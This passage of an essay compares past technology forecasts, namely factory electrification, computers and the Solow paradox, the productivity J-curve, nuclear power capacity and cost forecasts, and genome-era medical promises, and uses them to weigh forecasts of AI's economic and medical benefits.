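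3. **Each machine got its own motor.** Engineers call this unit drive. With no shafts overhead, a factory could occupy a single storey with lighter walls, and managers could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them. A change to one section no longer stopped the whole plant.

Most of the benefit came with the third step, which usually required a new building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) argues that electrification was slow before the 1920s largely because the old factories still worked, so replacing them didn't pay.

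An example shows why a sensible owner would wait to switch. Suppose a steam factory costs $80,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $60,000 plus $30,000 a year to pay for the building, or $90,000 in all. The owner can't recover the money already spent on the steam factory, so keeping it saves $10,000 a year. A new firm would have to pay $30,000 a year for either building, so it would choose electricity, at $90,000 a year against $110,000 for steam. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as old plants wear out and new ones open.

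Electricity also had to become cheaper. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, according to David. Large regional power stations replaced small generators. This required investment and new laws that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns.

The gains finally appeared in the 1920s. The growth rates below follow from the productivity indexes that Devine gives for American manufacturing.

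| Period | Output per hour worked, growth per year | Output per unit of capital, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 1.4% | −1.0% |
| 1899–1909 | 1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6% | 4.3% |

In the thirty years before 1919, manufacturers' output per worker rose while their output per dollar of capital fell. After 1919 both rose, as one would expect if factories were moving materials faster through cheaper buildings. By 1929 electric motors supplied 78% of the power that drove machinery.

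Total factor productivity, the output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by more than 5% a year in manufacturing between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1%. David and Wright found that this growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They looked for causes that affected nearly all factories at once, because a few lucky inventions would not have produced such a broad change.

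Researchers have traced the surge in US productivity in the 1920s to two causes, electricity and expensive labour. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which also raised productivity. Electricity surely contributed, because industries that electrified more also gained more output per unit of capital. But nobody can say how large the surge would have been if labour had stayed cheap.

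Even with both causes contributing, the gain to the whole economy was modest compared with those in AI forecasts. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing and 14% in farming, but by only about 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

David adds a mathematical reason to expect late gains. Suppose a new method cuts the inputs needed for a unit of output by a fraction g, and a share s of production uses it. Average inputs per unit are then 1 − gs, and productivity grows at the rate

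g × (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − gs).

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, the share of production that has switched, s, rises fastest when it reaches 50%. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth should peak slightly later, even if the technology never improves. Factory electrification roughly followed this pattern.

### Computers and the missing productivity

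In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, when businesses were buying computers in large numbers.

David thought three explanations were each partly right: the statistics missed the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, and the gains were real but slow to arrive.

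Bad measurement could not explain most of the slowdown. If statisticians overstate inflation, they understate the growth of real output. A commission concluded in the 1990s that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Even if all of this error applied to output and began only in 1966, correcting it would raise productivity growth from 0.04% to about 1.1%, below the earlier 1.4%. The error probably existed before 1966 too, in which case it explains less of the slowdown. The shift towards services, whose output is harder to measure, accounted for no more than about 12% of the slowdown in output per hour.

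Computers fell short of what was promised partly because, as the economist Daniel Sichel pointed out in 1997, businesses owned too few of them to affect the whole economy much. In standard growth accounting, a type of equipment's contribution to economic growth is its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. Between 1987 and 1993, computer hardware accounted for about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, while software accounted for 0.7% and grew by 15%. Together they added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth.

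David preferred the third explanation and thought offices were repeating the history of the factories. In the 1970s, firms had bought machines built for particular tasks, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these machines in the 1980s because they could do many things, but firms seldom redesigned work around them. Many employees used a personal computer mainly as a terminal for the old mainframe, much as mill owners had used a motor to turn the old shaft. Workers also spent time learning new software, which vendors kept changing.

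The two technologies had also reached a similar stage. Computers provided 4.9% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990, close to the motors' shares of factory power in 1899 and 1904. David concluded that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed. He warned against reading more into the similarity, which could be a coincidence and did not guarantee that a surge would follow.

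### The speed-up of 1995 and the forecasts after it

Growth in output per hour in American business then roughly doubled, from about 1.5% a year between the early 1970s and 1995 to about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Much of the improvement came from the industries that made computers and chips, and from those that used them heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade.

Many economists didn't foresee the speed-up in productivity growth. In their May 1997 paper "Waiting for Godot", Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Quandt accepted that computers might raise productivity growth in the long run but feared that "we may be condemned to an extended period of transition". The speed-up had already begun, but it was hard to see in the statistics. Even the official estimates published a year later, which David cites, showed output per hour growing by just 0.83%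 a year between 1988 and 1996.

Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, made a better forecast in July 1996, when he told Congress that computers and telecommunications were bringing about "rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events" in the economy. He was right about the direction and nearly right about the timing, though there was little statistical evidence for his view at the time. But in his testimony he didn't commit to a figure or say how long the change would last.

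Sichel's calculation was correct for 1987 to 1993, but it would have been a bad forecast, because firms soon began to invest far more in computers. By 2000 he and Stephen Oliner, also at the Federal Reserve, were crediting information technology with about two-thirds of the speed-up.

Forecasters then had to judge how long the fast growth would last. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel projected that output per hour would grow by between 2% and about 2.75% a year. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh projected 2.2% a year over the next decade, within a range of 1.3% to 2.9%. Growth over those ten years averaged about 2%, close to both projections, but that average combines a few very good years with a long slowdown. Growth fell to roughly 1.5% a year after 2004 and was lower still in the 2010s. Anyone who had used the central projections to plan for 2019 would have been much too optimistic.

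The official projections did worse. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office expected total output to grow by about 3% a year over the following decade, but it grew by less than 2% a year. The financial crisis of 2008 caused much of that miss, so too much optimism about computers explains at most part of it.

David's own forecast from January 2000 was more cautious and harder to score. He saw a "realistic prospect" of faster productivity growth from networked hand-held devices, electronic dealings between firms, and employees working from home. All three became common, but the productivity gain he hoped they would bring arrived early and faded after a few years. Most Americans had smartphones by the mid-2010s and working from home became widespread in 2020, long after productivity growth had slowed.

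Forecasters therefore erred in both directions about computing. In 1997 the pessimists expected slow growth to continue just after it had ended, and within a few years official forecasters expected fast growth to last, though it ended a few years later. Forecasting a range was the best protection against such errors, and the 2002 range of 1.3% to 2.9% included both the growth that followed and most of what people had feared or hoped for.

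### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a reason why new technologies can seem to fail at first. A firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to invest in assets that national accounts mostly ignore, such as retrained staff, new procedures and reorganized departments. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms build these assets and too high when they later use them. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

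Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm buys new software, and for a year ten of the workers redesign its procedures instead of making units. Statisticians count 100 workers and 90 units, so productivity appears to fall by 10%, although the firm has also produced valuable new procedures. The next year all 100 workers use those procedures and make 115 units, so productivity appears to rise by 28%. The real improvement is smaller, because some of those units are a return on the previous year's redesign, which nobody recorded as an investment.

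For a whole economy, growth accounting gives the approximate size of the error:

true growth − measured growth ≈ (a × growth of unmeasured investment) − (b × growth of the unmeasured stock).

Here a is unmeasured investment as a share of output, and b is the share of income that the accumulated stock of such investment earns. Suppose that in the early years a is 4% and unmeasured investment grows by 30% a year, while b is 1% and the stock grows by 20%. The accounts then understate productivity growth by 1.2 − 0.2, or one percentage point a year. Once investment levels off, the first term is zero. If b has reached 5% and the stock is still growing by 8% a year, the accounts overstate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year.

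Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected productivity figures for the missing investment tied to computer hardware and software. They estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures implied. That is a large gap, but it built up over decades. Spread over forty years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

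The estimate also depends on share prices. Investors value firms with many computers at more than the machines cost, and the three economists use this extra value to estimate the firms' unmeasured investment. But investors buy shares partly because of what they expect computers to earn later. If they are too optimistic, the estimate will include assets that don't exist. Anyone who applies the method during a boom is therefore treating investors' hopes for the technology as evidence that it is already producing benefits.

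A bigger problem for forecasters is that the low part of the J looks the same as failure. Firms reorganizing for a future gain and firms wasting money on a useless technology both report high spending and flat output. Weak productivity therefore can't show either that AI has failed or that a surge is coming.

### What the two histories imply for AI

People already use David's account to explain AI's slow start. For example, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, revisits his dynamo article and notes that an innovation may seem to hurt productivity growth while businesses are still learning to use it.

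AI could spread much faster than electricity did, because it reaches people through phones, computers and networks they already have. Electric motors needed power stations and factory wiring, and firms had to buy computers and connect them. The lag may already have been shortening. By David's rough measure, computers took 18 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of equipment services, whereas electricity took 25 years to make the same rise in its share of factory power.

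But existing networks shorten only the wait for access. A mill owner in 1900 who could buy a motor still had an old building, and an office worker in 1990 who had a computer still followed the old routine. A hospital can give every doctor an AI assistant in a week and then take years to change who may order a test, how it keeps records and who is liable for a mistake.

A better argument for optimism is that AI might do some of the reorganizing itself. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can plan a firm's move to new procedures and write the software they require. This could speed up what was the slowest part of the earlier transitions. The speedup is most likely where one owner can change the work without asking anyone, as in a small software company. AI would help less where the change requires a new building, a clinical trial or a new law.

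The histories of electricity and computing don't give a precise lag to apply to AI, and someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the starting date. About 37 years passed between Edison's first commercial power stations and the start of the surge in manufacturing, and 24 between the first microprocessor and the speed-up of 1995. If AI takes half as long as the microprocessor, or 12 years, its surge would begin around 2034 counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but should have begun in 2024 counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

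The history of electricity and computing is more useful for judging the size of AI's benefits. Electricity's best decade raised total factor productivity in the private economy by about 2% a year, and computers' best nine years added perhaps 1.5 percentage points to the yearly growth of output per hour. Economic growth of 10% a year would be far above anything seen with either technology. AI may be different because it can replace human thought as well as muscle and arithmetic, but anyone who argues this can't also use electricity and computing as evidence that AI's benefits will arrive.

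Electricity and computing are only two cases, and people study them because they succeeded. In 1915, a supporter of electric cars with Edison's battery could have argued that every great invention takes time, that roads and charging points were still missing, and that the gains would come once cities had adapted. Electric cars did eventually succeed, but nearly a century later and with different batteries. Other technologies never recovered from a slow start, and few economists write their histories.

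The label "general-purpose technology" has the same weakness. Its defining traits are easiest to see afterwards, so applying it to AI in advance is itself a forecast. David and Wright worried that the list of such technologies was already "getting out of hand", since it had come to include lasers and flexible manufacturing.

One can still look for evidence before the gains appear in national statistics. Devine cites engineers and factory owners who described the gains from rearranging plants while the change was under way. For AI, one could compare organizations that have rebuilt their work around it with similar ones that have only added it to their old routines, to see whether the rebuilt ones produce more with the same staff and equipment. If even the rebuilt ones gain little, a diffusion lag is a poor explanation for the missing benefits.

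## Official forecasts of nuclear power and what was built

Nuclear reactors produced electricity as physicists had said they would, but utilities built far fewer of them than governments expected. The case is useful because officials included dates and numbers in their forecasts, usually gigawatts of generating capacity. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about what a large reactor produces at full power. Capacity shows how widely utilities adopted the technology, though it is not itself a benefit.

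### American forecasts

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the government's nuclear programme from 1946, and later both promoted and regulated commercial reactors. *Time* reported the AEC's early prediction of 2 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1960. At the end of 1967, the magazine *Resources* listed the AEC's successive forecasts for 1980. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* gives the forecast for 2000, and the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2011* gives the outcomes.

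| Forecast made in | For | Forecast (gigawatts) | Outcome (gigawatts) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1960 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 51.8 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 1980 | 60–90 | 51.8 | 1.2–1.7 |
| 1966 | 1980 | 80–110 | 51.8 | 1.5–2.1 |
| May 1967 | 1980 | 120–170 | 51.8 | 2.3–3.3 |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 97.9 | 8–15 |

The 1962 forecast of nuclear capacity in 1980 was 23% too low. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission thought 150 gigawatts most likely, almost three times the actual capacity. The later forecast was less accurate even though it was made five years closer to 1980.

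The AEC raised its figures because utilities had suddenly begun to buy reactors, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and it expected the surge to continue. Counting the plants that were running, under construction or planned in October 1967 would have given a better forecast. They came to about 58 gigawatts, only 12% more than the country's nuclear capacity in 1980. The count was close partly by luck, since some of those plants were late or never finished and utilities ordered others afterwards. But for the forecast of 120 to 170 gigawatts to come true, utilities would have had to order at least as much capacity again and finish it within 13 years.

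This doesn't show that early forecasts are generally better. The 1950s forecast was five times too high. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the AEC predicted in 1962 that nuclear plants might make up as much as half of American generating capacity by 2000. In 2000 they made up less than 20% of capacity and supplied 20% of the country's electricity. The largest errors in the table, measured in gigawatts, are in the forecasts made in 1967 and 1972, during a boom in which utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year.

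### World forecasts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, has also published forecasts for decades. Its 1980 range for 2000 appears in Krymm and Charpentier, *Nuclear Power Development*, and the agency assessed the accuracy of its own later forecasts in *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007). The 1975 figure comes from *IAEA slower nuclear growth after Fukushima* (2011), published by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. The world had 350 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000.

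| Forecast made in | Forecast for 2000 (gigawatts) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2,300 | 6.6 |
| 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 2.9–4.7 |
| 1985 | 502–702 | 1.4–2.0 |
| 1990 | 404–430 | 1.2 |
| 1995 | 367–375 | 1.05–1.07 |

These forecasts improved with time, because reactors take so long to build that a forecaster in 1995 already knew of nearly every one that would be running in 2000. The IAEA describes its figures as plausible ranges rather than predictions, and its low estimates mostly counted plants under construction or firmly planned. But the outcome fell below the low estimate in all five forecasts, which suggests they were biased rather than just imprecise.

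By the 1990s some forecasters had become too cautious. Nuclear Engineering International (2005) reports that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, consistently made forecasts of nuclear power in 2000 that were too low, even as late as 1999. Most of the error was in the forecasts for the United States. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, forecasters didn't foresee that owners would keep old reactors running longer and operate them much better. American reactors produced 31% more electricity in 2000 than in 1990, from slightly less capacity. This helps explain why the EIA's forecasts were too low while the IAEA's forecasts, which were of capacity, were still a little too high.

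Forecasts rose again in the 2000s. In 2000 the EIA expected the world to have 303 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2020, but by 2005 it expected 411. The actual figure was about 390. The IAEA (2008) projected between 473 and 748 gigawatts for 2030. At the end of 2024 the world had 377 gigawatts, with another 64 under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. If all of those reactors open by 2030 and no others close, capacity will be 441 gigawatts, so the world seems unlikely to reach even the low projection. The IAEA has meanwhile raised its high projection for 2050 to 992 gigawatts.

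### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast about nuclear power was unofficial. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter", as Steinmetz had predicted in the 1920s. In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan, "as disease yields and man comes to understand what causes him to age".

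The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian, examines whether Strauss's forecast referred to fission, which splits atomic nuclei and powers existing reactors, or fusion, which joins them. Supporters of nuclear power have argued that he meant fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret, but his papers contain no evidence for this, and the rest of the speech was about fission. A few days after the speech, a radio interviewer asked him about commercial power from reactors, and he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he stressed that fusion was a very long-range prospect.

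Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body "ought not to indulge in predictions", but that "as a person" he felt free to make some. The electricity industry disliked the phrase. The trade journal *Electrical World* called it a delusion, and the president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel had been free, customers would still have paid for power stations and wires. But William Laurence, a prize-winning *New York Times* reporter, featured the phrase in articles and a book, and expected very cheap nuclear fuel within a decade.

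Critics are therefore unfair to quote the phrase as the view of the AEC or the industry, because both knew that reactors would require heavy investment. They also don't need the phrase to show that official forecasts were too optimistic, because the AEC's official 1972 forecast was at least eight times too high.

### What the plants cost

Utilities also underestimated what reactors would cost. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compared estimated and actual costs for 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Its figures are "overnight" costs at 1982 prices, which leave out interest and inflation. The percentages in the last column come from *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Falk 2008), a Congressional Budget Office study that used the same data.

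| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at start ($ per kilowatt) | Estimate at 90% complete | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 583 | 623 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 877 | 1,062 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,105 | 1,407 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,773 | 1,891 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,160 | 2,346 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 1,937 | 2,132 | 169% |

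Plants cost about three times their first estimates on average, an overrun of 207%. Utilities still underestimated costs when plants were 90% complete. Plants begun in 1974–75 took an average of 132 months to build instead of the expected 68. The true record is probably worse, because the sample leaves out abandoned plants.

Utilities raised their estimates, but only to about what earlier plants had cost, in effect assuming that costs would stop rising. Those starting a plant in 1974–75 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly what the plants begun in 1966–67 had cost by the time they opened, around 1974.

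Forecasters find it hard to correct for such a record even when they know it. Falk assumed that new reactors would cost about 25% less than the historical average, because the government had simplified licensing and a Japanese utility had built two reactors close to budget. He also noted that a new reactor in Finland was already late and over budget, and tested much higher costs. American utilities have since ordered and finished only two reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, which cost more than twice their original estimate.

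### Where the errors came from

Forecasters expected people to use much more electricity than they did. Krymm and Charpentier thought the world would have at least 5,230 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2000, just under 20% of it nuclear. It had 3,165 gigawatts, 11% of it nuclear. If they had known the true total but kept their nuclear share, they would have forecast about 620 gigawatts of nuclear capacity instead of 1,030, still well above the actual 350. Lower demand therefore explains roughly half of the miss, and nuclear power's smaller share explains the rest.

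That share was smaller partly because reactors became much more expensive. The real cost of building plants, including interest, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for those begun in 1966–67 to $3,100 for those begun eight years later. The Energy Information Administration found that about three-quarters of the increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment, and the rest from interest and rising prices during construction.

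Builders had hoped larger reactors would cost less per kilowatt. The EIA estimated that making a plant 25% bigger would have cut its cost per kilowatt by 12% if it had taken no longer to build. But a plant of that size took 18% longer, and costs rose by 22% with the extra time, which more than cancelled the saving.

The method of estimating costs was also poor. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, Komanoff (1985), a consultant and critic of the industry, describes how the government's contractor designed a plant on paper, priced the labour and materials, and added 10% to 15% for surprises. From the early 1970s the real cost of new plants rose by about 14% a year, so a single year could use up an allowance meant for the whole project. Komanoff says the Department of Energy never compared these estimates with actual costs. In 1977 the department expected reactors finished in 1986 to cost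 about half what such plants did cost.

Analysts who used the costs of completed plants made better forecasts. Komanoff forecast in 1981 that reactors finished in the mid to late 1980s would cost 1.75 to 2.65 times as much to build as coal plants. By 1985 the ratio for the decade's plants was averaging between 2 and 2.5. Komanoff assessed his own forecast, but the result fits Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasts based on measured trends are more accurate than those based on opinion.

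Finally, people reported the costs they hoped reactors would have as if they were actual costs. Irvin Bupp of Harvard Business School, whom Komanoff quotes, complained in 1978 of a "systematic confusion of expectation with fact". The most important example is the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which General Electric agreed to build in 1963 for a fixed $66 million. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the AEC, told President Johnson that it was an "economic breakthrough". But $66 million was only what General Electric would charge. The company expected to lose money on the plant and hoped it would attract other customers, which it did. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on fixed-price plants before they stopped offering them.

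Later cost figures had similar faults. An industry survey that found nuclear electricity was cheaper than coal in 1978 left out 12 of the 14 most expensive reactors, whose owners had withheld their data. One consultant to the utilities calculated cost trends by combining the costs of finished plants with the utilities' own estimates for unfinished ones, which made it look as though the rise in costs might be ending.

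Outsiders could have seen some of this at the time. Resources reported in its review of 1967 that manufacturers had been suspected of selling below cost, and that General Electric had more or less admitted it. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had expected nuclear electricity to cost 17% less than electricity from coal at one of its sites. A year later it said the two would cost about the same. The AEC published its forecast of 120 to 170 gigawatts in the same months.

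### The nuclear power race

In the early 1950s the United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. Walker and Wellock found that officials hurried mainly because they feared falling behind Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), described a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift towards it. Officials also wanted to show that atomic energy could do good as well as harm. Congress responded with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the field to private companies. The act required the AEC both to promote the industry and to protect the public from it.

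The hurry soon affected a decision about safety. In 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company answer the safety questions before the reactor ran. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray, who had warned of the race, voted against it. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public. The plant produced little electricity and closed in 1972.

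Competition between manufacturers then replaced competition between countries. In the late 1960s, manufacturers sold reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when nobody had run one larger than about 200. The AEC approved 38 reactors bigger than Oyster Creek before Oyster Creek opened. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600% but its regulatory staff grew by only 50%, so the average wait for a construction permit rose from about 12 months to more than 18.

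Safety research fell behind as well, partly because the AEC moved money from tests on existing reactor designs to the fast breeder. In 1970 and 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The model was too small and too different from a power reactor to show that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC had already approved dozens of large reactors whose safety depended on those systems, and it tried to keep the test results from the public.

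The haste did bring the United States some advantages. At the start of 1979 it had about 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, and the Soviet Union had less than 9. Reactors cooled by ordinary water, the type that American companies sold, became the world standard, though Gielecki and Hewlett give much of the credit to earlier military spending on submarines. The Soviet Union was also a weaker rival than Murray had feared. According to *Resources*, a Soviet deputy prime minister reportedly said in 1967 that his country would build no more nuclear stations because they could not compete with conventional ones, though it later built more.

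The United States and Britain led the race to nuclear power but didn't get the largest share of the benefits. In 2006 France got 78% of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with 19% in the United States and 18% in Britain. A slower American programme might have built fewer reactors, and nobody can know how its costs would have compared. But American utilities committed to dozens of large plants before anyone had learned from the first, and then had to pay for changes to half-built plants. More time between the first large reactors and the rest would probably have avoided some of that expense.

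### Whether regulation withheld the benefits

Supporters of nuclear power often reply that the forecasts were reasonable and that regulators and protesters prevented them from coming true. In 1980, for example, Krymm and Charpentier blamed "human and political factors" for the fall in worldwide orders from 52 reactors in 1974 to nine in 1978. They estimated that nuclear plants were still cheaper than oil and, in most industrial countries, coal, and pointed out that one country had refused to let a finished plant operate.

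Safety rules raised costs. The EIA estimated that, with other factors held constant, overnight costs for new plants rose by about 9% a year, presumably because of stricter rules. That figure could understate the rules' effect, since builders were gaining experience at the same time. Regulators added more requirements after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Falk found overruns of more than 250% on plants finished after the accident. Even Komanoff, on the other side of the argument, says the root causes of rising costs were new and stricter safety rules and managers who couldn't cope with them. If some of those rules were unnecessary, they deprived the public of a good deal of electricity that would have caused less air pollution than coal.

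But regulation can't explain the whole shortfall. Orders collapsed well before Three Mile Island, and by 1994 American utilities had completed no reactor ordered after 1973. Slower growth in electricity demand reduced the need for large power stations of every kind. Management also affected costs. Utilities that ran their own construction built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, though both faced the same national rules. The EIA could not separate the cost of changing rules from the cost of bad management, so we can't tell from its data how much cheaper the plants would have been under looser rules.

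The programme's own conduct caused some of the public opposition. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC gradually undermined confidence in its safety work by giving priority to promoting nuclear power. In 1956, for example, it refused to show Michigan's governor the experts' warning about the reactor near Detroit.

The reply also changes what the forecasts claimed, because a forecast of how much nuclear capacity a country will have is partly a forecast of what regulators will require and what voters will accept. A forecaster who expects the technology to spread only if the rules stay as they are should say so. In 1976 the chief cost estimator at the government's contractor did, testifying in New York that his firm's figures assumed no new safety rules after 1975. But according to Komanoff, the firm's reports for the government contained no such explicit warning, and officials used them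 for years as estimates of what reactors would cost. Amodei puts a similar condition on his forecast of cures when he warns about the drug approval system.

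## Promised cures from biotechnology and the human genome

AI's best-known promises are about medicine, and their closest precedent is the Human Genome Project, which sequenced almost all of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its leaders expected a leap in biological knowledge to bring cures, as Amodei does now. They gave some of their forecasts dates that have since passed.

### A patient in 2010

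The most detailed forecast came from the project's leader, Francis Collins. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), a lecture to Massachusetts doctors, he imagined a medical appointment in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests. A week later he learns that he has 2.5 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease, four times the risk of colon cancer and six times the risk of lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs, chosen to suit his genes, that reduce his heart risk to normal. He plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45, and his lung cancer risk persuades him to quit smoking.

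A real John could have bought genetic tests in 2010, but he would have learned little from them. *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010), a *New York Times* article, describes a test of 101 gene variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease. The variants didn't help predict which of 19,000 women fell ill over 12 years, and asking about family history worked better. John's doctor would probably have prescribed a statin, a type of drug first sold in 1987, because of his cholesterol and his father's early death.

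The lung cancer forecast did worse. In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) checked the lecture's assumptions and reported that nobody had found a gene that raises the risk sixfold. Smoking itself raises the risk 20 to 100 times, so John already had a much stronger reason to quit. They also cite a review of 18 studies that found no evidence that people change their behaviour when they learn their genetic risks.

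Geneticists underestimated how many genes affect common diseases. *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, written by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian around 2000, predicted that five to ten genes, and perhaps more, would be involved in diabetes. Later studies linked diabetes and other common diseases to hundreds of variants each, most with tiny effects. A variant that raises someone's risk by a tenth turns a 10% lifetime risk into 11%, which gives a doctor no reason to do anything differently.

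### The other deadlines

In June 2000 President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome. He said doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years", and called it conceivable that his audience's grandchildren would know the word cancer only as the name of a constellation (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, saw "at least the potential" for cancer deaths to fall to zero "during our lifetimes".

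Neither man gave a date. Cancer killed about 1,500 Americans a day in 2000 and kills about 1,700 a day now, because the population has grown and aged. The age-adjusted death rate has fallen by more than a quarter, but much of the decline came from less smoking and earlier detection.

Less than an hour after the ceremony, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs would come. The *White House Press Briefing* (2000) records that Venter was now more cautious, saying that the diseases people care about most could take longer. Collins expected genetic risk tests for common illnesses within ten years and "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20. The table combines these forecasts with those from his lecture and his article with McKusick and Jegalian.

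| Forecast | Due | Medical practice at that date | Medical practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human DNA sequence | 2003 | Finished, except for about 8% that was too repetitive to read | Gaps filled by 2023 |
| Tests of healthy people's genetic risk for common diseases | 2010 | On sale, but mostly poor predictors | Better predictors, but not part of most routine care |
| Drugs matched to a patient's genes to bring heart risk to normal | 2010 | Not available | Doctors still rely mainly on cholesterol, blood pressure and family history |
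| Genetic tests as standard before prescribing many drugs | 2020 | Standard for a few drugs, such as abacavir for HIV | Standard for more drugs, but still a small share |
| Gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | Very few | Some in trials; more success in other diseases, such as high cholesterol |
| Genetic profile of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Routine for some cancers, such as advanced lung cancer | Common in advanced cancer, but many patients have no matching drug |
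| "Complete transformation" of treatment | 2015–2020 | No | Large changes for some cancers and rare diseases |

The sequencing forecast, which was about a capability, came true two years ahead of the project's original schedule. The forecasts about diagnosis came partly true. Those about treating common diseases mostly did not come true by the predicted dates, although Collins had warned in his lecture that new therapies would generally need "many more years of intensive research".

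Collins judged his own forecasts more generously. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he reproduced six predictions for 2010 from an old slide and concluded that all had come true, with some caveats. They included genetic tests for a dozen conditions, a US ban on genetic discrimination, and unequal access to genetic medicine. But the slide's predictions were more modest than the lecture's, and the one about tests required only that they be available. Collins had taken commercial tests himself and admitted that many of their predictions had limited medical value. He also wrote that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

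### More knowledge, but fewer drugs per dollar

The genome forecasts followed two decades of similar hopes for biotechnology. Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, found that by several measures the industry's output had not kept pace with research spending. They saw slow, gradual change like that of other technologies. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes their warning of a "substantial mismatch" between reality and policymakers' expectations. A longer study with the same main title, *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2007), also concluded that the idea of a revolution exaggerates how fast and how far medicine has changed.

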